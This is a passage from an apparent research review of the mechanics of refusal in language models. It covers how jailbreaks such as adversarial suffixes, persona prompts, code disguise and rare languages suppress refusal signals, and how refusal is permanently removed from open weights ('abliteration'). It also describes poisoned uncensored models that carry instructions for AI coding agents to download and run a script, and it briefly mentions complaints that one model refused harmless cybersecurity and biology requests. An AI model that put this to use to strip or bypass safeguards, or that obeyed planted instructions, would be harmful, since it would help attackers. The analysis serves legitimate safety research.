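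Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) made the most direct comparison of training methods in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They trained three base models to refuse in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on answers that reason about safety before deciding, and a preference method called ORPO. Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods, though plain fine-tuning and ORPO produced the most similar pair. In Llama and Qwen, the difference between harmful and harmless activations peaked in a band of layers after plain fine-tuning or ORPO, but grew gradually through the model after fine-tuning on reasoning. The training data also differed, because ORPO needs paired answers and used about 11,000 prompts, while the other methods used 20,000. Even so, the direction clearly depends on how developers teach refusal as well as on the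 base model.

### How a repeated first word concentrates the change

Labunets starts from the first word of the refusals in the training data to explain why so many kinds of harmful request end up sharing one direction.

A model scores each possible next word by multiplying its final activation by an output vector that belongs to that word. Training on a refusal that begins with "I" raises the score of "I" relative to the alternatives. The change in the final activation that would do this fastest is

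push = **w**(target word) − average of **w** over all words, weighted by their current probabilities

where **w** is a word's output vector. Suppose a model could begin its answer only with "I" or "Sure" and gave "Sure" a probability of 0.9. The average would be 0.1**w**(I) + 0.9**w**(Sure), so the push would be 0.9 × (**w**(I) − **w**(Sure)).

That expression does not depend on the subject of the request. Requests about explosives and fraud would push the activation the same way, from "Sure" towards "I". In a real model, the expected words vary somewhat between requests, so the pushes vary too, but they all contain the output vector of "I". If thousands of training responses begin with that word, their effects add up along a shared direction.

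The link between this push and the refusal direction is less direct, because training changes the model's weights, not its activations, and the weights affect every request at once. The push also applies at the end, whereas the refusal direction works best when computed in the middle layers. Labunets proves that a concentrated push stays concentrated as training carries it back through the layers if the layers stretch all directions by similar amounts and treat all requests alike. Real layers meet neither condition exactly, so Labunets also measures what happens in practice.

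### Measuring the concentration

The measure is stable rank, which estimates how many directions a set of vectors really uses. It is the total squared length of the vectors divided by the share of it that lies along the single direction capturing the most. If all the vectors lie on one line, that direction captures everything and the stable rank is 1. If they divide equally among four perpendicular directions, the best one captures a quarter and the stable rank is 4. For vectors stacked as the rows of a matrix **M**, the formula is

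stable rank = (sum of the squared singular values of **M**) / (largest squared singular value of **M**)

Labunets applies it first to the training targets. Each refusal's first word becomes a vector with a 1 in that word's position and 0 everywhere else, so different words are perpendicular. For these vectors, the stable rank has a simple form:

stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the commonest word)

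If 90 of 100 refusals begin with "I", the total squared length is 100 and the "I" direction accounts for 90 of it, so the stable rank is 100/90, or about 1.1. With four equally common openings, it is 100/25, or 4. The stable rank depends only on how common the most frequent opening is, so in the first example it would still be about 1.1 if the other 10 refusals began with ten different words.

Real chat models are near the bottom of this scale. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and that a Gemma 7B chat model began 96.7% with "I am unable". Because all of these start with "I", the stable rank is at most 1.04. Training data can be more varied. In Labunets's experiments, the refusals in the dataset had many more openings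 than OLMo's own refusals.

Labunets then compared two sets of vectors in OLMo 2 1B. One contained the differences between the activation on each harmful request and the average harmless activation. The other contained the changes in activation that one tiny training step on a refusal's first word would cause. Both sets had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3, out of a possible 60 for the 60 requests. Training steps towards refusals moved activations along the refusal direction, and steps towards compliant answers or random English words moved them the opposite way.

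This fits the explanation but does not fully confirm it. When two groups of activations have averages that are far apart, differences measured from one group's average will have a low stable rank, whatever separated the groups. Labunets also took the training steps on the finished model, so they show the effect of further refusal training, not of the original training. The match was also only partial, with an average cosine similarity of 0.56 between the main axis of the training changes and the refusal direction in a middle layer. Once Labunets subtracted the averages, the remaining overlap in that layer depended more on the dataset than on whether the target was a refusal.

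### Varying the opening words

If repeated openings make refusal narrow, varied openings should make it broader and harder to remove with one direction. Labunets tested this by fine-tuning OLMo 2 1B to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions that it normally answered. Every run used the same questions, but the refusals used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 equally common first words. Labunets compared the models when each first refused at least 60% of the questions, so that differences in refusal rate would not distort the result.

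More openings produced a higher stable rank, especially in the middle and late layers, and ablating the difference-in-means direction removed fewer refusals. In two runs that Labunets followed throughout training, ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and at most 37.5 points with 16. That is a difference of 7 refusals on 40 questions, and chance could account for much of it. In both runs, vulnerability to ablation peaked during a short part of training and then declined, so the comparison also depends on when it is measured.

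The model had already learned to refuse before the experiment began, and fine-tuning extended its refusals to a new subject. Training that creates refusal for the first time may work differently.

Labunets lists other limits. The theory covers supervised fine-tuning, not preference training or reinforcement learning, and only the first word of each answer. The experiments used one small family of models, English text and small sets of prompts. Labunets computed and tested each direction on the same requests, which favours the attacker, and did not try erasing several directions at once. This last limit matters most for defence, because Piras and colleagues often succeeded by erasing several directions where erasing one had failed, so spreading refusal over more directions may only make an attacker erase more of them. Labunets regards varied refusals as one way to harden a model, but unlikely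 to be a complete defence.

### Why training acts mostly on the first few tokens

Labunets's explanation depends on the first word of an answer largely determining whether the model refuses, and Qi and colleagues had already found good evidence that it does. They supplied the opening words of two base models' answers to 330 harmful requests. The table gives the share of answers that were harmful.

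| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A base model can evidently continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can succeed by teaching little more than how to begin one. Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of chat models and their base models throughout harmful answers. The probabilities differed greatly at the first few tokens and much less afterwards. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 7B Chat went on to produce harmful content 42% of the time, rising to 57% with 40 tokens. Qi and colleagues use the term "shallow safety alignment" for safety training that mainly changes the first few tokens.

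The push in Labunets's account helps to explain this, because it shrinks as the model assigns the right word a higher probability. In the example with two words, the push falls from 0.9 × (**w**(I) − **w**(Sure)) to 0.01 × (**w**(I) − **w**(Sure)) once "I" has a probability of 0.99. After "I cannot", a base model already predicts most of what follows, so training on the later words of a refusal changes it little. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, assuming that the later words are almost certain. In the two Llama base models they measured, the probability of the next word rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off nearer 0.5. Later words should therefore have a smaller but not negligible effect on training.

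*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a different reason. Early tokens receive training signal from every later prediction because they influence all of them. That would apply to any text, whereas Lyu and colleagues' explanation depends on refusals being predictable, but both effects could occur together. Qi and colleagues also point to the data. People rarely write an answer that starts to help with a crime and then refuses, and a model that always refuses at once never starts a harmful answer that reinforcement learning could correct.

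Refusal is shallow if training changes only the first few positions of an answer, and narrow if training changes activations along only a few directions. Repeated opening phrases link the two properties, because training acts most strongly at the position where nearly every example has the same target. But a model could use one direction at every position, so training that also changes later positions would not necessarily involve more directions.

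Later work indicates that a model's recognition of harm continues well past the opening of its answer, even though its tendency to act on that recognition does not. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers. At those tokens, harmful and harmless content became easier to distinguish as the answer grew longer. Lyu and colleagues also found that a short piece of harmful text placed partway through a refusal can turn it into a harmful answer, so the weakness extends beyond the first few words.

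Shallow alignment is avoidable. Qi and colleagues reduced it by training on examples that return to a refusal after a harmful start. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that preference training in stages suppressed unsafe words about three times as much in total as standard DPO, with a similar gain between positions 20 and 100 of the answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallowly aligned. Its method keeps the change early in the answer but replaces the stock opening with a written assessment of the request. The differences between the trained and untrained models spread across that assessment and peak near the decision that follows it.

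## How the refusal signal builds across layers and how jailbreak prompts weaken it

A jailbreak can interfere with refusal at any point between the request and the first word of the answer. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) divides the computation behind a refusal into three stages. The early and middle layers compute whether the request calls for a refusal. The middle layers write the result along the refusal direction, and attention heads spread it across the prompt's tokens. If the signal is strong enough, the later layers turn it into the words of a refusal.

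### Features that feed the signal

Lee, Breck and Arditi studied the first stage in Gemma 2 2B. They computed the gradient of the projection on the refusal direction at the end of the prompt, which shows what small change to an early layer's activations would raise the projection fastest. They then looked for sparse autoencoder features that point the same way as the gradient, because strengthening such a feature should strengthen the refusal signal in later layers.

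The researchers wrote three harmless requests that they expected to be close to the border between answering and refusing.

| Subject of the request | Some of the features that push towards refusal |
|---|---|
| Hugging a person | Sexual content, sexual violence, domination |
| A laboratory experiment with a new bacterium | Death, infectious disease, apocalypse |
| Getting a client to pay for a service | Scam, hiding, fake |

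Gemma normally answered all three requests. When the researchers added one of these features to the prompt's activations, the model typically refused and gave a matching reason. With the infectious-disease feature, it warned of a "potentially dangerous pathogen", and with the scam feature, it declined to explain how to scam people. The features that worked most strongly against refusal of the hugging request concerned friendly gestures and farewells. Randomly chosen features had less effect on the refusal signal.

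A commenter objected that models seem to decide first and justify it afterwards, so a matching reason is weak evidence about the decision. The measured rise in the refusal signal is better evidence, and shows that reading a request as harmful can cause a refusal, at least for three handwritten prompts in one small model. Ordinary refusals may work differently. The researchers did not analyse requests that Gemma already refuses, where they expected the signal to be too close to its maximum for the gradient to be informative.

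### The components that write it

Many attention heads contribute to the refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much each head wrote along it, compared with what the head wrote along similar directions. The strongest head supplied 11.7% of the total and the top ten supplied 45%, but it took 67 heads to reach 80%. MLPs wrote 38% of the signal at the point of measurement.

An attention head that adds little to the signal directly can still matter if later heads depend on it. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, looked for such heads in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2 2B, using harmful requests and politically sensitive questions about China. In each model, removing a "gate" head in a middle layer weakened most of the later heads tested (five of six in Qwen, three of five in Phi and two of three in Gemma). Qwen's gate supplied less than 1% of the final signal directly, so a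 ranking by direct contribution would have missed it.

The gates had little effect on what the models wrote. Phi refused all 30 test prompts with or without its gate, and still refused 18 of them after Frank disabled 26 heads across several layers. Arditi had found similar redundancy among Llama 2's refusal heads.

Attention and MLPs seem to play different roles in refusal. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, studied 18 pairs of base and chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They converted the activation before and after each component into word scores, then measured how much the component raised the scores of refusal words relative to compliant ones. On harmful requests, MLPs had a stronger effect than attention in all 18 chat models. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 64% of the MLPs' positive contribution in the chat models, compared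 with 23% in the base models. Early attention layers contributed more to separating harmful requests from harmless ones, and already did so before safety training.

Weng and colleagues also tested whether the two roles are connected. Changing the output of earlier attention layers shifted the final refusal score. Restoring the later MLPs to their original outputs reversed much of this shift, while restoring later attention layers reversed substantially less. The late MLPs therefore seem to convert the output of earlier attention layers into a refusal.

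These results are compatible with Reblitz-Richardson's lower figure for MLPs because the two studies measured different things. A score based on words tends to give more weight to late layers, since they have to turn any internal signal into words, while a score based on the refusal direction gives more weight to the heads that write the signal earlier.

Attention heads carry the refusal signal in transformers, but refusal does not require attention. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) finds a refusal direction that controls behaviour in Falcon-Mamba and RWKV-6, which pass information between tokens by other means.

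The timing also changes in reasoning models. In six Qwen models, Weng and colleagues could detect harmfulness throughout the chain of thought, but the MLPs' push towards refusal words stayed weak until the answer began. The decision could still happen during the reasoning, as Yamaguchi and colleagues' results suggest, because refusal words aren't needed until the answer starts. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) traces a sudden loss of refusal in reasoning models to a small fraction of attention heads that suppress refusal.

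### A persona that blocks refusal late

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found that a model can compute a refusal signal and still not refuse. They derived a "compliant persona" direction by comparing activations when a model was told to answer fully with those when it was told to be evasive. They then added this direction at a late layer while Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B processed 313 harmful requests. The table shows the results for Llama.

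| Intervention | Refused | Harmful answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Persona added | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Persona added, refusal direction added at an earlier layer | 2.6% | 95.8% | 1.6% |
| Persona added, refusal direction added at two later layers | 65.5% | 24.6% | 9.9% |
| Persona added, then removed at the same layer | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Persona added, then removed at a later layer | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
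| Persona added, random direction removed at that later layer | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% |

The persona direction enters after the middle layers have written the refusal signal, so it can't change how those layers process the request. Adding more of the refusal direction before that point did not restore refusals, but adding it afterwards partly restored them. Zhong and Li conclude that the model computes the refusal but fails to express it. The same pattern was weaker in Qwen, where the refusal rate fell from 69.0% to 31.9%, then rose to 75.7% when they removed the persona component at the later layer.

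The 96.8% is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing a direction at the layer where it was just added mostly undoes the addition. The 85.9% is more informative because other components had already processed the altered activation by that later layer, and removing the random direction there restored nothing.

The failure of the early refusal direction is also hard to interpret. Llama Guard 3 flagged 98% of the resulting answers as unsafe, but GPT-4o rated the harmful information in them at an average of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 3. The two interventions together may have damaged the model's output.

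Zhong and Li argue that the persona does more than cancel the refusal signal, because the persona and refusal directions are far from opposite (their cosine similarity is −0.18 in Llama). But a long enough persona vector can cancel the signal even at that angle. The two directions were likely to be somewhat opposed from the start, since the evasive instructions included explicit orders to refuse.

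The answers in the table's last column affect scoring because they contained no stock refusal phrase, yet neither of two automatic judges rated them harmful. Counting only refusals would suggest that the persona jailbreaks the model 98% of the time. The average StrongREJECT score, which rates harmful content from 0 to 1, was 0.07 and would suggest that the model is largely safe. The rate of harmful answers was 42% under Zhong and Li's three categories.

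They describe the remaining 56% as typically incoherent or off-topic. Some were probably polite deflections, because the unmodified Qwen also gave such answers to 26% of the requests and both steered models stayed coherent on 50 harmless prompts.

### What an adversarial suffix does

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues ran Qwen 1.8B on 128 harmful requests that it normally refused, each presented alone, with an adversarial jailbreak suffix, and with random text of the same length. At the last token of the prompt, activations aligned strongly with the refusal direction for the plain requests and for those with random text. With the adversarial suffix, the alignment fell to about the level of harmless requests.

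The eight attention heads that wrote most strongly to the refusal direction normally attended to the harmful request. When the suffix was present, they attended to it instead, and their contribution to the refusal direction fell sharply. Random text did not have this effect, so the extra length was not the cause.

This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is correlational and comes from one suffix in one small model. A direct test would be to force the heads to attend to the request again and check whether the model refuses.

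The result seems to conflict with Zou and colleagues' finding that Vicuna's activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones when a suffix was present. Arditi and colleagues noted the contrast themselves. If harm and refusal are separate signals, both findings can be true, because the suffix could suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal was weak across the jailbreak prompts they tested, while the harm signal stayed strong in some of them.

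### Jailbreaks that suppress different signals

Chua and colleagues measured both signals in Llama 3.1 8B under three other jailbreaks. They used only successful attacks and took the measurements at a late layer, where the harm and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular.

| Jailbreak | How it disguises the request | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Asks the model to play a persona | Present | Suppressed |
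| PAIR | Rewrites the request | Suppressed | Present |
| CodeAttack | Hides the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

DAN fits the explanation for suffixes. It also uses a persona, but this doesn't confirm Zhong and Li's account, because a low refusal signal at a late layer could mean either that the model never computed the signal or that something removed it. Weng and colleagues likewise found that some jailbreaks had weak signals at both stages, while others mainly weakened the step from recognising harm to refusing.

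The signals partly returned once the model began to answer. Under DAN and PAIR, both signals were present during the response, and activations resembled those of ordinary harmful answers. The rise was weaker under CodeAttack. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model detects the harmful content it is writing too late to change its response. They measured each jailbreak at the token where its signal peaked, which makes the recovery look stronger than it would at a typical token.

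### Multiple-choice questions

An ordinary change of format can weaken refusal, much as a jailbreak does. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* compares multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the questions in WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even when they refused the open-ended version most of the time. Their multiple-choice answers to these questions were correct about as often as their answers to questions they never refused. A multiple-choice score therefore measures what a model knows but gives little evidence of whether it would refuse.

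For questions that Llama usually refused when open-ended, the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction was 0.11–0.12. It was about 0.035 when the same questions were multiple-choice, and about 0.03 for harmless prompts. Growth of the activation in other directions may explain part of the drop, because it lowers cosine similarity even if the projection on the refusal direction stays the same.

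Most of the effect came from the instruction to reply with a single letter. Adding it lowered the probability of a word that usually begins a refusal from about 0.5 to 0.05. Listing the options and describing the task as multiple choice had a much smaller effect. Llama's choice of letter formed over a few middle layers, while its refusal of an open question built up gradually over many.

To test whether choosing a letter competes with refusing, the researchers disabled the ten heads that contributed most to the answer letter. In Llama, the probability of a refusal word rose from below 0.01 to about 0.05, while disabling random heads had almost no effect. This supports the idea that the two compete in Llama, but most of the suppression remained, and Qwen showed no such recovery.

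### Requests in other languages

Models refuse less reliably in languages that were rare in their training data. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated 572 harmful requests into 13 languages. The table gives the share of these requests that each of three models answered.

| Model | English | German | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
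| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

The models nevertheless seem to use the same refusal direction in every language. Ablating a direction computed from English prompts greatly increased compliance in other languages, and directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked just as well. Adding the English direction reduced Gemma's compliance in Yoruba from 58% to 28%, and to zero in most other languages. Directions from different languages were also nearly parallel. However, the researchers had first discarded harmful prompts that the model was unlikely to refuse, so these directions describe cases where refusal worked.

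Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to weaker separation between harmful and harmless prompts. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones, Llama scored 0.50 in English but 0.22 in German and 0.32 in Yoruba. Jailbroken prompts fell between the harmful and harmless groups. But Llama was far safer in German than in Yoruba, even though it separated the groups less well in German, so this score alone does not explain the differences in safety between languages.

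In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tested three models in 18 languages, using harmful and harmless prompts with matched sentence structure. In languages with moderate amounts of training data, such as Hindi and Turkish, simple classifiers could still detect harm from the activations, but the signal along the refusal direction was often too weak to trigger a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifiers' accuracy approached chance in the late layers, so the models seemed to lose the harm signal as well. If so, strengthening the link between the harm signal and refusal might help in Hindi but would do little in Yoruba, where the models would first have to detect the harm.

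Translated requests written in an unfamiliar script also often got past refusal in Korean and Hindi, but almost never in French. The success rates probably overstate the danger in the rarest languages, because Ifebi and colleagues counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, even if the model had misunderstood the request.

### Jailbreaks the account does not explain

PAIR is the clearest exception among the jailbreaks described above, because the model complied even though the refusal signal was present at the end of the prompt. Something may have blocked the signal later, as the persona direction did, or the direction may have less control over behaviour at the late layer where Chua and colleagues measured it. For CodeAttack, a low harm signal accounts for the missing refusal, but it doesn't explain how the model understood the request well enough to answer it without representing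 it as harmful.

This account also doesn't cover attacks that supply the beginning of the answer, because they act after the prompt. Qi and colleagues made Llama 2 continue harmful answers this way, and the refusal signal at the end of the prompt may have been normal.

Multi-turn attacks spread a harmful goal over a conversation, so no single message needs to look like the requests used to compute the refusal direction. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) describes experiments by Bullwinkel and colleagues on Crescendo, which escalates gradually. As the conversation went on, Llama 3 8B's activations on its own final response moved towards those for harmless single prompts. Condensing the conversation into one prompt produced similar activations, which suggests the content matters more than the number of turns.

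## Removing refusal from open-weight models

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can permanently remove the refusal direction and share the edited model, whereas a jailbreak prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so the model still refuses harmful requests made without it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* introduced this weight edit in 2024. By July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, hosted thousands of models labelled uncensored.

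### Why ablation can be permanent

While the model runs, directional ablation has to erase the refusal signal each time a component writes it to the residual stream. But the residual stream is a running sum, so if a token's activation starts with nothing along the refusal direction and no layer adds any, the model never represents that direction.

A layer's weights determine which directions it can write to, so changing them can prevent it from writing to one direction without blocking the thousands of others. This has the same effect as ablating that direction while the model runs.

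The edited model runs like any other, so its users don't need to know what a refusal direction is. The original developer can't restore the safeguard in copies people have already downloaded.

### The 2024 HarmBench comparison

Arditi and colleagues compared the edit with existing jailbreaks on HarmBench, a benchmark that uses a trained classifier to judge whether an attack succeeded. They tested 159 harmful requests on six models from the Llama 2 and Qwen families. GCG, one of the strongest existing jailbreaks, is an algorithm that tunes a separate adversarial suffix for each request. The table gives attack success rates. The first two result columns and the last one use each model's default system prompt.

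| Model | No attack | Direction removed | Direction removed, no system prompt | GCG suffix for each request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% | not tested |

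A single edit worked about as well on the two smaller Qwen models as GCG, an attack that must be run separately for each request. The edit was much less effective than GCG on the Llama 2 models when the system prompt was included. Without it, the edit's success rate rose from 22.6% to 79.9% on the 7B model and by even larger factors on the other two Llama 2 models. Removing the system prompt had no similar effect on the Qwen models.

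HarmBench requires the default system prompt, which makes sense for a model behind a website, where the company controls the prompt. But someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave it out, so the results without a system prompt better indicate how much protection remained once Llama 2's weights were public.

Llama 2's default system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, while Qwen's is minimal. Further tests suggested that this contrast does not fully explain the difference, and the researchers think the two families may respond differently to system prompts in general.

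The result for Llama 2 with a system prompt also seems to depend on the method, since Piras and colleagues had no success on the 7B model when they erased one direction under similar conditions.

### Whether publication added to the risk

Arditi and colleagues estimated that their method could remove refusal from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing. They acknowledged that it made removal easier because, unlike earlier methods, it needed no training or examples of harmful answers. But they argued that it did not substantially change the risk of releasing a model's weights, because fine-tuning could already undo safety training with little loss of ability. They also thought that policymakers needed to know how fragile the safeguards were.

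This argument is convincing for attackers who could have fine-tuned a model themselves, but weaker for people who might download an edited model without ever making one. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, makes this distinction in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the publication Transformer. He says determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but offering edited models to everyone is a different matter. Once one person has edited a model, everyone else needs only the file. A cheap, simple method probably increases the number of such files, though fine-tuning would have produced some of them anyway.

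Costs have stayed low for larger models. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost of removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. The Chinese company Z.ai released this model in August 2026, and it has 320 billion parameters according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The $1,200 may be for a different method from the 2024 edit, so the two costs are not directly comparable, but a company or a criminal group could easily afford either.

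### Uncensored models in late 2026

Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026. The tags are the uploaders' own descriptions and don't measure how the models behave or who uses them. The count includes models uncensored by fine-tuning as well as by removing a direction, and it misses models whose uploaders used none of these tags. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* that uncensored models are hard to study partly because they are hard to find among the many models on the platform. The tagged models were also a small share of the total. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the security firm malspark scanned 3.27 million public model repositories in November, which would make the July count about 0.2%.

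Hugging Face does not ban models merely for lacking refusals. Its policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. A general-purpose model without safeguards can write malicious code, but its maker may not have designed it for that. The company explains in *Announcing our new Community Policy* that models are harder to moderate than static content because their risks need deeper analysis.

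Enforcement seems to depend partly on how an uploader advertises a model. In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name indicated it was for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found that other unrestricted models from the same uploader were still available in November, as were models that other developers openly marketed for attacks. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only that model.

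Some of these files also endanger the people who download them. Malspark found five supposedly uncensored models that carried hidden attacks and had been downloaded 2,428 times in total by November 27. Two contained a Windows trojan, and three contained instructions meant to make AI coding agents download and run a script. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), all five were disabled on Hugging Face by November 29, but one was still available on another platform. People looking for an uncensored model may have to trust an unknown uploader, though removing refusal does not itself create this danger.

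A commercial market has also developed. In *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, Wright (2026) reports for Gizmodo that Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, sells access to models it advertises as AI that "doesn't say no". On August 31, the company launched a version of GLM-5.3 from which it had removed the refusal mechanism by orthogonalization, the technical name for the permanent edit. It says the model's other abilities are unchanged, but there is reason to doubt this because all 13 models edited in 2024 lost points on TruthfulQA.

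A company spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models still won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse material or self-harm. Wright found no US federal policy that required developers to build these or any other particular safeguards into their models, and a new voluntary system of government checks before release exempted open-source models.

### Security testing and the case against it

Security testers often need the same help as attackers. They may have to write code that breaks into a system to find out whether it is vulnerable, and their requests to a model don't always show whether they have permission. Abliteration promotes its model for this kind of work. Wright notes that when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that the model refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology.

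Hugging Face's experience is the strongest example for this side. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of its infrastructure in July 2026 and gained access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company used AI to detect and analyse the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that the guardrails on American models hindered the defence, and that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open model. The episode is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct defenders in an emergency and that having a model they can run themselves is useful, but weaker evidence that defenders need models with no safeguards.

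Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the edit only "turns a model into an answering machine". Weidmann also says that most demand comes from legitimate research, according to 何's (2026) Taiwanese summary of the article, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. Download counts can't confirm this because they don't show what people do with a model. Woodward accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities, but calls them "a natural magnet for the bad guys".

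Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* reports that some criminals have turned to uncensored models, and that sellers of criminal AI services advertise connections to tools for sending email, scanning websites for weaknesses and checking stolen card numbers. Lin and colleagues likewise report that uncensored models power malicious services. Criminals also jailbreak ordinary commercial models, according to Talos.

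George Kurtz, chief executive of the security firm CrowdStrike, called abliterated models "certainly problematic". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, objected to American companies "commercializing access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation". Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, argued that the benefits don't outweigh the risks, partly because nobody can control a model after its release.

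Much of this disagreement is about whether defenders can get the same help through access that developers can revoke. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai objects that such schemes leave control with a few companies, and says smaller security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools. Arditi, whose paper introduced the edit, told Transformer, "I honestly feel a bit torn." According to 何's summary of the interview, Arditi would like a middle way between models that developers control completely and models with almost no restrictions, and would like researchers to study how to customise models without removing every safeguard.

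### Willingness and ability

Removing refusal makes a model attempt requests it would otherwise refuse, but does not add knowledge or skill. A small model from 2024 might respond to a request for an attack program with one that does not work. A high attack success rate on HarmBench is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous an edited model is.

Even successive versions of one model can differ greatly in ability. Vonk reports Anthropic's results on 100 tasks that required taking full control of a program by exploiting a flaw in it. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4%, Claude Mythos Preview on 6%, and both GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on none. An edited GLM-5.2 would therefore have been much less dangerous on this kind of task than an edited GLM-5.3. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had similar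 cyber abilities.

On another test, building complete exploits for known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On this measure, an openly available model was now close to one that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release. Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial interest in the comparison, but outside testers also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. This was the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

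For GLM-5.3, removing refusal may add less danger than these results suggest, because its safeguards were already weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time. Stokel-Walker reports that with its safety restrictions removed, the model complied with every harmful request in a separate set of Anthropic's tests. An edited copy saves an attacker from having to jailbreak the model, but most of the danger comes from the original model's capabilities.

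It is less clear how much harm has followed. On October 6, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the case for banning open models was weaker because nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 (summarised in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). By the end of the month, a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures had led him to reconsider, and he wrote that AI's cyber risks were starting to materialise (Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). Disclosures alone don't establish that attackers used an open model, let alone one with refusal removed. Attackers also rarely announce which model they used, so the lack of public attributions in early October was weak evidence of safety.

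### Why private weights make a difference

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models on servers they control. Users send and receive text, so they can't measure the models' activations or edit their weights. These models may well have a refusal direction too, but outsiders can't access it to erase it.

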